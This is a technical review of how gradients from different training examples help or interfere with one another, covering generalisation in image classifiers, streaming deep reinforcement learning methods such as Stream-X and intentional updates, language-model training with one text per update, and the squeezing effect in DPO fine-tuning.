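A network large enough to memorise random data can still generalise when trained on real data. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) proposes that whether a network generalises depends on how the gradients of its training examples combine. When many of these gradients point in similar directions, their average is large, and removing any one example hardly changes it. A step along that average should also reduce the loss on new examples. When the gradients have nothing in common, the network has to fit each example separately.

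They measure coherence by

α = ‖average gradient‖² / average of ‖gradient‖²

and multiply it by the number of examples, m. The result is 1 if all the gradients are at right angles and of equal length, and m if they are identical. Chatterjee and Zielinski interpret it as the number of examples that a step on one example helps, counting itself.

Their smallest illustration is a linear unit with four training examples, each with one feature of its own and one shared by all four. At the start, mα is 2.5, because a gradient step on one example changes the output on each of the other three by half as much as it changes the output on that example. Gradient descent from zero ends with a weight of 0.8 on the shared feature and 0.2 on each of the others. On a fifth example, with the shared feature and a new one of its own, the unit's output is 80% of the way to the target. Without the shared feature,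 mα is 1, and the unit still fits all four training examples perfectly, but its output on the fifth is 0.

They then trained two ResNet-50 residual networks, one on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the other on the same labels with every photograph replaced by random noise. Both networks fitted their training data almost perfectly. With real photographs, mα in a sample of 50,000 examples rose to about 40 and stayed around 20 during most of the fall in loss. With noise, it usually stayed below 5. In both cases it began and ended near 1, so low coherence late in training does not by itself indicate memorisation.

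Chatterjee and Zielinski divided ImageNet into examples that networks reliably learned early and examples they learned late, and found higher coherence, meaning more closely aligned gradients, among the early ones. When they trained on one example at a time, early and late examples took about equally long to learn. This suggests that the early examples were easier because of what they had in common, rather than because each was easy on its own.

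The strongest evidence comes from changing the training rule. For every weight, Chatterjee and Zielinski used the median of the gradients from three small batches instead of their average, so a gradient component that is large in only one batch has little effect. On real photographs, this reduced the gap between training and test accuracy from 47.2 to 43.3 percentage points. With half the photographs replaced by noise, the gap fell from 77.1 to 25.9 points. The network learned the real half but not the noise, and it learned nothing when trained on noise alone.

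Much of the reduction in the gap between training and test accuracy on half-noise data comes from lower training accuracy, so it overstates the gain in generalisation. A network that fits no random examples cannot have a large gap on them. The smaller reduction on real photographs is more informative because the network fitted almost all of that training data. But taking a median also changes the size of the steps and the amount of noise in them, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of coherence.

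### Objections to the hypothesis

Chatterjee and Zielinski prove a bound on the generalisation gap that falls as coherence rises, but they describe it as extremely loose. The bound depends on coherence, α, through the factor √(1 − α). In a sample of 50,000, this factor is 0.9998 when mα is 20 (α = 0.0004) and 0.99998 when mα is 2. The bound is therefore almost the same for the real photographs and the noise, so it cannot explain why the network trained on photographs generalised and the one trained on noise did not.

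The measure can also fail to separate the two cases. When Chatterjee and Zielinski trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on noise, mα reached about 40, as high as for ResNet-50 on real photographs. AlexNet peaked at more than twice that value on real photographs, but 40 is still hard to reconcile with the idea that it learned each noise example separately. In the first layer, mα stayed near 1 on the noise. Chatterjee and Zielinski attribute the high average over the network to the first layer memorising the examples and the higher layers then processing its outputs in the same way.

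There is also a risk of circularity. To first order, a training step lowers the test loss exactly to the extent that the training gradient aligns with the test gradient. Summed over small steps, alignment between training and test examples therefore accounts for the fall in test loss by definition. The hypothesis makes the stronger claim that alignment among the training examples alone determines how well the improvement carries over. It still leaves open why real data should produce aligned gradients. Chatterjee and Zielinski's partial answer is that layers reinforce one another. In small examples, a larger weight in one layer increases the gradient for the matching weight in the next, so a shared feature grows faster than the others.

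*A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio* (Shehper and Vaswani, 2026) offers more recent, indirect support. The ratio measures how strongly a network's output weights and the activity they receive concentrate on the same few directions. Shehper and Vaswani measured it in small transformers trained on arithmetic and similar tasks, where a network often memorises the training set long before it generalises. The ratio was lower at memorisation than when the network began to generalise, and it ended above 0.65 in networks that did generalise. With 128 inputs to the output layer, a ratio above 0.65 corresponds to fewer than about 30 directions.

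They also trained language models with 3 billion parameters on 200 million to 100 billion distinct tokens, processing 2 billion tokens in each run. The ratio stabilised when a model generalised, but it dropped sharply as overfitting approached. The difference between the ratio and its value in a run without overfitting closely tracked the generalisation gap.

This fits the coherent-gradients hypothesis that networks generalise by building up gradient directions that examples share. In the output layer, examples with similar hidden activity and similar errors produce similar gradients, and repeated steps along those gradients would concentrate the weights. But Shehper and Vaswani did not compare the gradients of different examples, so they did not test the hypothesis directly. Many other explanations of generalisation would also predict more concentrated weights.

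### An apparent contradiction

Bengio and colleagues found that lower inner products between gradients went with smaller generalisation gaps in classifiers, with a correlation above 0.9 among the image classifiers. They did not find this in temporal-difference learning. The classifier finding seems to conflict with both the stiffness results and the coherent-gradients hypothesis.

Bengio and colleagues compared the two kinds of learning on the same pictures of house numbers and everyday objects. The classifiers saw whole pictures. The agents first saw a small window in the middle of each picture and could move it to reveal more as they tried to name what the picture showed. Both used the same network architectures. The researchers varied the networks' width and depth, and varied the number of training pictures from 20 to 50,000.

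The contradiction arises partly because the two measures are defined differently. For this comparison, Bengio and colleagues used the gradients of the output without dividing by their lengths. Stiffness uses the gradients of the loss and ignores their lengths. The table shows how these quantities differ for a linear unit and two inputs of length 1 whose dot product is 0.8, with half the squared error as the loss.

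| Errors on the two examples | Inner product of output gradients | Inner product of loss gradients | Cosine of loss gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and −1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| −0.1 and −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.8 |
| −0.1 and 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.008 | −0.8 |

The inner product of two examples' output gradients is the same whether the examples help or harm each other. In deep networks, it also depends heavily on the size of the weights. In a ReLU network with five layers and no biases, making every weight 10% larger multiplies the inner product by 1.1⁸, or about 2.1, but doesn't change the predicted labels or the cosine between the output gradients. A low inner product can therefore mean small weights rather than less agreement between examples.

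The stage of training also matters. Fort and colleagues followed networks over time and saw stiffness fall as overfitting set in. Bengio and colleagues compared separately trained networks and say their classification result holds when training stops early. They suggest the two findings may be compatible because the cosine falls once a network overfits, but its weights and gradients also grow, so the unnormalised inner product may be smallest just before overfitting begins. Fort and colleagues' own comparison of learning rates is consistent with this, since a shorter reach was not associated with lower accuracy across runs.

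Together, these differences remove the logical contradiction, but they do not show how much of the correlation among classifiers comes from gradient size. Computing stiffness for the same classifiers, separately for each number of training pictures, would help settle this.

### Learning from one's own predictions

Bengio and colleagues used the same measure for classifiers and temporal-difference agents, so differing definitions cannot explain why the two differed. They suspect the cause is bootstrapping, in which an agent's targets depend on its own predictions for later states.

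Suppose an agent estimates the values of six successive states as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, with no rewards or discounting. Each estimate is 1 lower than the next, so all but the last need to go up. If the estimates are instead 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, the errors are just as large but alternate in sign. Neighbouring states usually look alike and have a positive kernel between them, so in the second case correcting one state's estimate makes its neighbours' estimates worse.

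Bengio and colleagues tested the effect of bootstrapping in three Atari games. When a network learned fixed values supplied by an already trained agent, a gradient step on one state typically lowered the error on states up to about ten moves away. With Q-learning, a common form of temporal-difference learning, the improvement on neighbouring states was more than ten times smaller, and with some optimisers the error on them rose slightly.

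Bengio and colleagues also varied the amount of bootstrapping in one game, Ms. Pac-Man, using TD(λ). At λ = 0 the target depends on the prediction for the next state, and as λ approaches 1 it depends increasingly on the actual rewards that follow. Larger values of λ increased the cosine similarity between gradients at neighbouring states. Cosine similarity does not depend on the gradients' size, so larger gradients cannot explain the increase. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* also finds that deep reinforcement learning agents are prone to memorisation, and attributes this to the lack of structure in their early targets.

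Bootstrapping is unlikely to explain the whole contrast. Bengio and colleagues also trained networks on two regression problems with fixed targets, predicting house prices and the forces in a robot arm. Over all training-set sizes taken together, the correlation was weakly negative, as it was for the temporal-difference agents. Classification may differ from both because of its softmax and loss function. At a fixed number of training examples, though, regression sometimes gave a positive correlation, more like classification.

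### Comparisons across training runs

The correlation above 0.9 was measured across networks trained on very different amounts of data. The amount of data alone predicted most of the generalisation gap, with a correlation below −0.91 in the classification, regression and temporal-difference experiments. If more data also reduces the inner products in classifiers, the gap and the inner products will correlate even if neither affects the other. When Bengio and colleagues held the amount of data fixed, classifiers still tended to show a positive correlation, so the amount of data isn't the whole explanation. But those networks differed in width and depth, which can also affect both the gap and the inner products.

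Liu and colleagues trained 720 agents, half of them with target networks, on two simple control tasks and compared interference with how far each agent's performance fell below its earlier best. The two were strongly correlated in the agents with target networks. Wider networks had more interference and larger drops in performance, so width could account for part of the correlation. Many agents without target networks never learned well, so they had little knowledge to lose and measuring their interference was uninformative.

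If interference rises before performance falls, an engineer could use the rise as a warning without knowing the cause. But this correlation does not show that reducing interference would prevent the fall, and it may not hold for networks or tasks outside the range tested.

The TD(λ) experiment gives evidence of cause for the first half of Bengio and colleagues' explanation, because it varied the reliance on bootstrapping while keeping the game and the stored experience the same. It shows that less bootstrapping makes neighbouring gradients more alike. Testing the second half, that poorly aligned gradients make agents generalise worse, would require an experiment that changes the alignment and then tests the agents on situations they have not seen.

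## Training with one example per update

Training with one example per update has failed most often in temporal-difference learning. In reinforcement learning, an example is a transition, which consists of a state, the agent's action, the reward and the next state. A streaming agent updates its network once on each transition as it arrives, then discards the transition. Early reinforcement learning methods worked this way, but most deep reinforcement learning methods store past transitions, often a million of them, in a replay buffer and compute each update from a random batch.

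Streams are hard to learn from partly because successive transitions are strongly correlated. An agent walking down a corridor sees nearly the same view for many steps, so its updates can disturb the network's outputs for other places, as blocked training does.

Bootstrapping also makes the targets change as the network learns, and Bengio and colleagues found that it makes gradients at neighbouring states less aligned. Finally, errors and gradients can vary in size by orders of magnitude, and when each update uses only one transition, an extreme gradient isn't averaged with others.

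### The stream barrier

Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, use the term "stream barrier" for the failure of deep reinforcement learning algorithms to learn stably from a stream, even after tuning. For the paper's 2026 revision, they tested five methods on 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks. Three were standard deep methods (DQN, PPO and SAC) limited to storing one transition at a time. The other two, Q-learning and incremental actor-critic, never needed storage, but their original versions did not use deep networks.

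For each method and task, they tried 30 settings and reran the best one 30 times. The table gives median scores across tasks, where 0 means no better than random actions and 1 means the best average result of any method in the comparison. Two agents in the table were built with Stream-X, their proposed remedy, and used one fixed setting for all tasks.

| Method | Atari games | Control tasks |
|---|---|---|
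| DQN, one transition | below 0.001 | – |
| Q-learning | 0.148 | – |
| SAC, one transition | – | 0.044 |
| PPO, one transition | – | 0.072 |
| Incremental actor-critic | – | 0.003 |
| Stream-SARSA (Stream-X) | 0.975 | – |
| Stream-RAC (Stream-X) | – | 0.519 |
| DQN, a million transitions | 0.662 | – |
| Better of SAC and PPO on each task, with normal storage | – | 1.0 |

Incremental actor-critic diverged on 35 of the 50 control tasks, but Q-learning learned something on many games, so the barrier does not always cause complete failure. The search for settings used much shorter runs than the final test (12.5 million frames instead of 200 million on Atari), so it could have missed settings whose benefits appear late in training.

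Elsayed and colleagues then varied how much experience DQN, SAC and PPO could store. Median scores stayed poor with small and moderate buffers and recovered with larger ones, though not always steadily. The methods clearly depend on stored experience, but the recovery could have several causes. A large buffer makes the examples in a batch less correlated, averaging over the batch reduces noise, and the agent can use each transition many times.

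### The Stream-X recipe

Stream-X adds several components to an existing streaming method. It rescales each input using its running mean and variance, and divides rewards by a running measure of their spread. Layer normalisation rescales the pre-activations in each layer to have mean 0 and variance 1. These components keep the inputs, rewards and pre-activations in a similar range as the stream changes.

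The optimiser limits the step. If u is the proposed change to one weight, it computes

v_new = max(β v, |u|)

w_new = w + α u / (v_new + ε)

Here α is the step size, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and β is 0.99995, so v decays slowly after a peak. Because v_new is never smaller than |u|, no weight can move by more than α in one step.

Suppose the proposed changes to a weight have long had size 0.1, and then one of size 10 arrives. RMSProp, with a typical decay rate of 0.999, would move the weight by about 30α, because its running average has risen only slightly towards the new size. The Stream-X optimiser moves it by α. But this leaves v at about 10, so the next change of size 0.1 moves the weight by only about 0.01α, and v takes almost 14,000 steps to halve.

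This limit applies to each weight separately, so many small weight changes can still add up to a large change in the output, and an update can overshoot its target. The 2024 version of Stream-X used a different optimiser, ObGD, which scaled down the whole update according to the summed size of its components. Elsayed and colleagues replaced ObGD partly because it can make each weight's step very small in a large network.

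Sparse initialisation limits the overlap between inputs by setting 95% of the weights to zero at the start. Each unit initially responds to only a few of its inputs, so a step on one example changes fewer of the weights that a dissimilar example uses. Elsayed and colleagues expect this to reduce interference early in training. The overlap can grow later because all the weights remain trainable, whereas a sparse activation function acts throughout training.

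Most Stream-X updates also use an eligibility trace, a decaying sum of recent gradients. With the settings used, a gradient's contribution halves about every three steps. Each update therefore uses the error on the current transition to correct the estimates for the last few states too, so it is slightly broader than a pure single-example update.

The effect of removing a single component depended on the task. Without the new optimiser, the agent's performance collapsed on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, while performance on a simulated humanoid depended most on layer normalisation and input rescaling. In the Atari game Enduro, only removing the optimiser made much difference. However, the agents without the optimiser made plain updates with a step size chosen for the optimiser's bounded updates, so they might have performed better with a more suitable step size.

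Elsayed and colleagues also tested a streaming agent on a changing task, switching the floor under Ant between high and low friction every two million steps. Their Stream-AC agent did at least as well on each return to a floor as on the previous visit, while SAC's performance collapsed after the first switch and never recovered. They scored the last quarter of each period, after 1.5 million steps of renewed practice, so the result shows that Stream-AC recovered well but gives little indication of how much it retained.

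### Choosing the change in the output

A fixed step size determines how far the weights move for a given gradient, but the resulting change in the output can be far too large or too small. In *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) start from the desired change in the output and solve for the step size.

Suppose the target minus the output is δ, and the output's weight-gradient is g. By the one-step formula, a gradient step with step size α changes the output by approximately α δ ‖g‖². To remove a fraction η of the error, this change must equal η δ, so

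α = η / ‖g‖²

For a linear unit, g is the input. The table compares a fixed step size of 0.1 with the step size that halves the error, for three inputs that each have an error of 1. The last column shows how much the error-halving step changes the output for (1, 1).

| Training input | ‖g‖² | Error removed with α = 0.1 | α that removes half the error | Resulting change at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
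| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.2% | 25 | 5 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 20% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (10, 10) | 200 | 2,000% | 0.0025 | 0.05 |

The fixed step size barely reduces the error on the smallest input and changes the error on the largest from 1 to −19. The adjusted step size halves the error on all three inputs.

For linear units, this is the normalised least mean squares rule, which Nagumo and Noda published in 1967 as a way to identify an unknown system's behaviour from its inputs and outputs. With η = 1, it is also the Kaczmarz update. The critical step size, about twice a full correction, corresponds to η = 2.

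Extending the rule to reinforcement learning requires deciding what the update should control. In temporal-difference learning, a step that raises the estimate for one state usually raises its target too. If two successive states have identical gradients and the agent discounts the next state's value by a factor of 0.99, raising the first estimate by 1 raises its target by 0.99. Halving the gap between them would require moving the estimate by 50 times the original gap. Sharifnassab and colleagues therefore treat the target as fixed during the update and control only the change in the current estimate. For the part of the agent that chooses actions, they control the change in the log-probability of the action it just took.

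The full method adds eligibility traces, RMSProp-style scaling and a limit on extreme errors. With the same settings for all tasks, it outperformed the 2024 version of Stream-AC on most of the control tasks tested. On Atari, it was competitive with methods that use replay. Some tasks still needed tuning. In one, which involves turning an object with a finger, many runs were unstable until η was reduced.

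They also removed parts of the Stream-X recipe from both agents. The table shows average returns on two tasks.

| Version | Ant, intentional | Ant, Stream-AC | Humanoid, intentional | Humanoid, Stream-AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5,513 | 4,898 | 6,227 | 4,920 |
| No reward scaling | 5,423 | 558 | 5,534 | 1,011 |
| No sparse initialisation | 3,818 | 2,039 | 2,503 | 610 |
| No input rescaling | 4,509 | 3,604 | 718 | 382 |
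| No layer normalisation | 2,323 | 2,541 | 2,776 | 651 |

Intentional updates made reward scaling almost unnecessary on these tasks, which makes sense because removing a fixed fraction of an error works the same way whatever units the rewards are in. Intentional updates did not replace the other components.

### The reweighting objection

Dividing each update by ‖g‖² increases the relative influence of examples with small gradients. This changes only the speed of learning if some setting of the weights fits every example, but it also changes the final weights if the examples conflict. For example, a unit might have one weight and two equally common training examples, input 1 with target 1 and input 2 with target 0. Ordinary least squares gives a weight of 0.2. With normalised updates and a small η, the weight settles around 0.5, because the second example no longer counts four times as much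 as the first.

Sharifnassab and colleagues reply that a streaming agent has no fixed set of examples to converge on, so keeping up with a changing stream matters more. They consider the objection more serious for choosing actions. Suppose one action has an advantage of 2 over the agent's average behaviour and a squared gradient of 4, while another has an advantage of 1 and a squared gradient of 1. Dividing each advantage by its squared gradient gives the worse action the larger effective advantage, 1 against 0.5. Their experiments still produced good results, but they would prefer a step size that does not depend on the action.

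### Interference, overshoot and noise

When training fails at batch size one, the cause may be overshoot, interference or gradient noise. Overshoot occurs when the update moves the output for the current example past its target, as with the input (10, 10) and the fixed step size. Checking the same example against the same target after the step can reveal overshoot.

Interference can occur without overshoot. In the first row of the intentional-update table, the step removes half the error on (0.1, 0.1) but moves the output for (1, 1) by 5. If that output was already correct, the step adds far more error there than it removes on (0.1, 0.1). Only a test on other inputs would reveal this.

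Gradient noise is the chance difference between one example's gradient and the average gradient. Suppose a network has only one input, whose target is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so the best output is 1. If each update halves the error on the current target, the output keeps fluctuating around 1, with a typical deviation of about 0.58, even though no update overshoots its target and there are no other inputs to interfere with. Averaging over many samples of the target or taking smaller steps would reduce the fluctuation.

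Sharifnassab and colleagues tested for overshoot directly. On three control tasks, they divided the actual change in the output by the intended change. For value estimates and action log-probabilities, the 1st and 99th percentiles of this ratio were all between 0.87 and 1.08. Their method therefore largely prevents overshoot, at least without eligibility traces, which they turned off for this test. They didn't measure the ratio for the methods that fail, so something other than overshoot may cause those failures.

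Their work also provides some evidence on interference. Without sparse initialisation, the humanoid agent with intentional updates lost more than half its return. Overshoot is unlikely to explain this, because intentional updates already control the change on the current example. Greater overlap between inputs is a plausible explanation, but the drop could also come from the different features a dense network starts with. And on a task where the humanoid has to stand up, the agent did better without sparse initialisation.

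Sharifnassab and colleagues also tested a safeguard for the rare updates that need a very large step size because the current gradient is tiny. The safeguard compares each squared gradient with its running average. If that average were 2, it would cut the step size for (0.1, 0.1) from 25 to 2.5, and the side effect on (1, 1) from 5 to 0.5. The safeguard did not improve results on the control tasks, which suggests that these extreme side effects were not limiting performance, though interference from typical steps could still matter.

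One can study noise separately from correlation by keeping the replay buffer and shrinking the batch. Obando-Ceron, Bellemare and Castro did this in *Small batch deep reinforcement learning* (2023) with QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns. Reducing the batch from 32 transitions to 8 improved results on 38 of 60 Atari games. No learning rate they tried with a batch size of 32 did as well as a batch size of 8. Adding random noise to the targets at the larger batch size also helped, though not equally in every game.

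More gradient noise therefore doesn't necessarily hurt an agent that samples from a large buffer. But a batch of 8 averages over eight transitions, so noise could still be a problem at batch size one. The benefit also depended on the algorithm, since plain DQN improved with smaller batches only when its targets included rewards from several steps instead of one.

In *Squeezing More from the Stream*, Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026) studied correlation between successive updates. When they gave a streaming version of DQN a buffer of five transitions, its average Atari score, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of scores, rose from 0.12 to 0.13, where 1 is human level. Five recent transitions are probably too similar to help much, and may also be too few to average out the noise.

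They also trained agents on an extra task, predicting their own future hidden activity. From each of this task's gradients, they removed the part that pointed along a running average of the task's earlier gradients. For the QRC(λ) agent, the extra task raised the Atari score from 0.03 to 0.61, and removing the repeated direction raised it only to 0.62. The gains on two sets of simpler games were larger but still within the uncertainty. Because the method left the main value updates unchanged, it doesn't test whether correlation between those updates causes the stream barrier.

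Nilaksh and colleagues found a clearer case of conflicting updates in the same study. Adding the prediction task to a Stream-X agent lowered its score from 0.23 to 0.13, and the extra updates often pointed against the main ones. When the researchers kept the task but removed the part of each extra update that lay along the main update, the score rose to 0.37. This conflict is between two losses rather than two examples. Removing part of an update also makes it smaller, which could explain some of the gain.

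Noise and overshoot often act together, because a random error can trigger an oversized step. Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, describe this as one way a robot's policy can collapse. They trained a four-legged robot in simulation with large batches, then switched to one-transition updates and introduced a broken leg, a slippery floor or a shifted goal. Streaming updates improved success rates by up to 90% over the original policy, although results on object-handling tasks were weaker and less stable. The choice of optimiser affected stability, but the ObGD versions used eligibility traces and the Adam version did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of step size.

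### Language models at batch size one

Language models don't seem to face the same barrier, since Marek and colleagues trained them stably with one text per update. In their largest model, plain gradient descent without momentum matched a standard AdamW setup that used 512 texts per update, though they had not tuned that setup. In the 124-million-parameter model, where they tuned the learning rate for every optimiser, Adam with one text per update matched large-batch training, and plain gradient descent did slightly worse.

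Adam needed one important adjustment. A setting called β₂ controls how quickly its running average of squared gradients forgets. With the usual value of 0.95, an old gradient's contribution halves in about 14 steps. At 512 texts of 1,024 tokens per step, this is about 7 million tokens, but at one text per step it is only about 14,000. Marek and colleagues kept the number of tokens constant by changing the setting to

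β₂_new = β₂^(B_new/B)

where B is the old batch size and B_new the new one. Going from 512 to 1 changes β₂ from 0.95 to 0.9999. When they repeated an earlier experiment in which batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than larger ones, this rule alone removed the disadvantage. Some reports of instability with small batches may therefore reflect poor settings rather than a basic limit.

The same adjustment would be risky for a stream with sudden large gradients. Elsayed and colleagues calculate that RMSProp can move a weight by up to 1/√(1 − ρ) times the step size, where ρ corresponds to β₂. This limit is about 4.5 at ρ = 0.95 but 100 at ρ = 0.9999. Marek and colleagues' models trained stably at 0.9999, so isolated gradients large enough to approach this limit are probably rare in language-model training.

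Marek and colleagues suggest two reasons why small batches work. The first is that small steps don't overshoot in directions where the loss curves steeply, so there are no oscillations for momentum to damp. The second is that language model training usually stops well before convergence, while the average gradient is still large compared with the noise. They illustrate the first idea with a two-variable example, but do not measure overshoot or interference in the language models.

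Language-model pretraining also differs from streaming reinforcement learning in several ways that should make single-example updates easier:

- Each update averages over all the token predictions in a text, although these are not independent.
- Consecutive texts usually have little to do with each other, whereas consecutive transitions are nearly alike.
- The next token in a text is a fixed target, whereas an agent's targets change with its weights.
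- Each residual of a softmax output lies between −1 and 1, while a temporal-difference error can be of any size.
- A language model's mistakes do not affect which text comes next. An agent that starts to act badly also collects worse data.

No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. Pretraining a language model at batch size one on texts sorted by topic would be a good start, because it would make successive examples correlated while leaving the targets fixed and the residuals bounded. Marek and colleagues' main reason for not recommending a batch size of one is that batches of one or two texts used 30 to 70% less of the hardware's computing capacity than larger ones. They advise using the smallest batch that keeps the hardware busy.

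## Effects on other prompts when a language model is fine-tuned

Fine-tuning continues the training of a language model that can already write, usually on thousands of prompts with good answers. These examples cover only a tiny share of the prompts the model will receive, so much of the benefit comes from their effect on its answers to other prompts. A model that learns to refuse one set of harmful requests also refuses others. But the same kind of effect can make it refuse harmless requests or lower the probability of answers that the training favours. It can also pass on unrelated traits, as when a model trained on lists of numbers generated by a teacher model that prefers owls comes to prefer owls too.

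### From single labels to whole answers

A language model predicts an answer one token at a time. Each token has its own context, which consists of the prompt and all the tokens before it, and training on an answer corrects the model's prediction in every one of these contexts. For the token at position m of some other answer, Ren and Sutherland write the effect of one gradient step as

Δ log π_m ≈ −η Σ_l A_m K_ml G_l

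The sum runs over the tokens of the training answer. A is the normalisation and G is the prediction gap, both from the one-step formula for classifiers, and K_ml is the tangent kernel between the two contexts.

The context for each predicted token includes the prompt and the answer so far, so the kernel depends on both. Two answers to the same question start from the same context, and their contexts diverge as the wording does. When the same answer follows two different questions, the contexts share more text with each token of the answer. Training a model on one answer can therefore change the probability of other answers to the same question, as well as the probability of that answer after other questions.

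The full kernel is far too large to compute for a language model. A training answer of 100 tokens and another answer of 50 tokens give 5,000 pairs of contexts, and the kernel for each pair has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 50,000. Ren and Sutherland instead estimated a lower bound on its magnitude from the changes they observed in the log-probabilities. They found that the relative influence of different kinds of answer stayed fairly stable during fine-tuning, which they need to assume to apply a one-step formula to a long run.

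### What learning one answer does to others

Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned six Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used 5,000 examples from each of two public datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, which pair each prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of up to 14 kinds of response. They measured these after every 25 updates, each on four examples, so the changes between measurements show the combined effect of many steps.

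The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, which trains only on the preferred answers. The table shows how this stage affected several kinds of response to a training prompt.

| Response | Log-probability during training |
|---|---|
| The preferred answer to this prompt | rises throughout |
| The preferred answer to another training prompt | rises throughout, more slowly |
| A rephrasing of the preferred answer | rises slightly, then falls |
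| The rejected answer | rises slightly, then falls |
| The preferred answer to a prompt outside the training set | rises slightly, then falls |
| The preferred answer with its words shuffled | falls throughout |

Training on the preferred answer also raises the probability of similar responses, through the kernel. Since probabilities add up to 1, it also pushes down the probability of every other response, including similar ones. A response made of shuffled words has little in common with the preferred answer, so its probability is only pushed down.

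Ren and Sutherland suggest that some responses become more likely and then less likely because the upward pull fades as the errors on the training answers shrink, leaving the downward push dominant. This seems incomplete, because the downward push comes from the same errors and should fade too. Perhaps early updates mostly teach what good answers have in common, such as their tone and format, while later ones teach the exact wording of particular answers. That would fit Fort and colleagues' finding that a step on one picture helps other pictures less and less as a network overfits.

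Both kinds of unrelated answer are good answers to some other question, but only those in the training set kept rising in log-probability. Learning an answer to one question therefore makes a model more likely to give that answer to another. Ren and Sutherland propose this as an explanation for a kind of hallucination in which a model borrows facts or phrases from an unrelated training answer. They measured log-probabilities and did not count how often the models made such mistakes.

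Examples can be similar in this sense without having similar content. In one experiment, training on an answer that ChatGPT had rephrased raised the probability of other ChatGPT rephrasings more than that of the original answer, even when the meanings differed. The effect apparently came from ChatGPT's phrasing.

### The squeezing effect

Some training methods also lower the probability of unwanted answers. Suppose a model continuing "The film was" gives "good" a probability of 0.7, "fine" 0.2 and "bad" 0.1. To make "bad" less likely, we can take a gradient step that increases the cross-entropy loss for that word. With a step size of 1 on the logits, this adds 0.7 to the logit for "good" and 0.2 to the logit for "fine", and subtracts 0.9 from the logit for "bad". The table shows the result, and what happens when we make each of the other words less likely instead.

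| Word pushed down | "good" | "fine" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| "bad" | 0.832 | 0.144 | 0.024 |
| "fine" | 0.876 | 0.056 | 0.069 |
| "good" | 0.594 | 0.280 | 0.127 |

The step that lowered the probability of "bad" also lowered the probability of "fine", which it did not target. The logit for "fine" rose, but its probability fell because the rise was smaller than the probability-weighted average of the three logit changes, 0.44. "Good" gained all the probability that the other two words lost. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

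They prove that such a step always lowers the word it targets and always raises the most likely of the others. For a small step, any other word i gains probability only if

p_i > Σ p_j² − p_y

where p_y is the probability of the word pushed down. If all words are equally likely, the right-hand side is zero and every other word gains. If one word dominates and the step targets an unlikely word, the right-hand side is large and almost every word loses. In a test with 50 labels, Ren and Sutherland pushed down a label with a probability of about 0.00001. The most likely label gained, and all the others fell, including three that had been fairly likely.

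Ordinary training steps weaken as they succeed, but steps that push a label's probability down get stronger. The residual for that label approaches −1, its largest magnitude, as the probability approaches zero.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Its loss is

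−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻) ] )

where π is the model's current probability, π_ref is its probability before DPO, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. Each step pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, both with strength β(1 − a), where a is the value of σ in the loss. This value starts at 0.5 and approaches 1 as the model separates the two answers, which gradually weakens the push.

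The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so it can improve while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls faster. This happened in Ren and Sutherland's experiments. Rephrasings of the rejected answers also fell faster than rephrasings of the preferred ones, although DPO had trained on neither, so the updates affected similar answers through the kernel.

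Ren and Sutherland found that almost every response they tracked became less likely during DPO. To find out where the probability had gone, they summed the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answer. This total rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. The log-probability of the preferred answers had risen less during supervised fine-tuning, from −130 to −90. This concentration of probability on the most likely tokens is expected from the squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland suggest also makes a model prone to repeating phrases. The other responses lost probability faster when DPO followed longer supervised fine-tuning, which makes predictions more peaked.

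The three-word example leaves out the upward push on the preferred answer. When both pushes act in the same context, the squeezing disappears. If "fine" is the preferred word and "bad" the rejected one, the combined step raises the logit for "fine" by 1, lowers the logit for "bad" by 1 and leaves "good" unchanged. The probabilities become 0.547, 0.425 and 0.029, so the preferred word gains as intended. But once the two answers have diverged, their tokens have different contexts and the pushes no longer cancel exactly. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this and leave the interaction between the pushes for later work. They also cite Razin and colleagues (2025), who emphasise how similar the two answers' hidden activities are.

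The rejected answers in a fixed collection usually come from people or other models, and the model being trained may assign them very low probability. Answers sampled from the model itself are ones it tends to give. Lowering their probability is more like lowering that of "good" in the table, where both alternatives become more likely. This may be one reason DPO works better with freshly sampled answers. Ren and Sutherland tracked only training on fixed answers, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

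If DPO makes other responses less likely because it pushes down answers that were already unlikely, making those answers more likely beforehand should help. To test this, researchers fine-tuned a 1.8-billion-parameter model on both the preferred and the rejected answers, then ran DPO as usual. The probabilities of other responses fell more slowly than in a model fine-tuned only on the preferred answers. Before DPO, two AI judges favoured the new model's answers in 47% of comparisons with the other model's. After four passes of DPO, they favoured them in 69% and 60%. However, the new model had trained on twice as many answers in the first stage, which could account for some of the improvement.

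### Later work on squeezing

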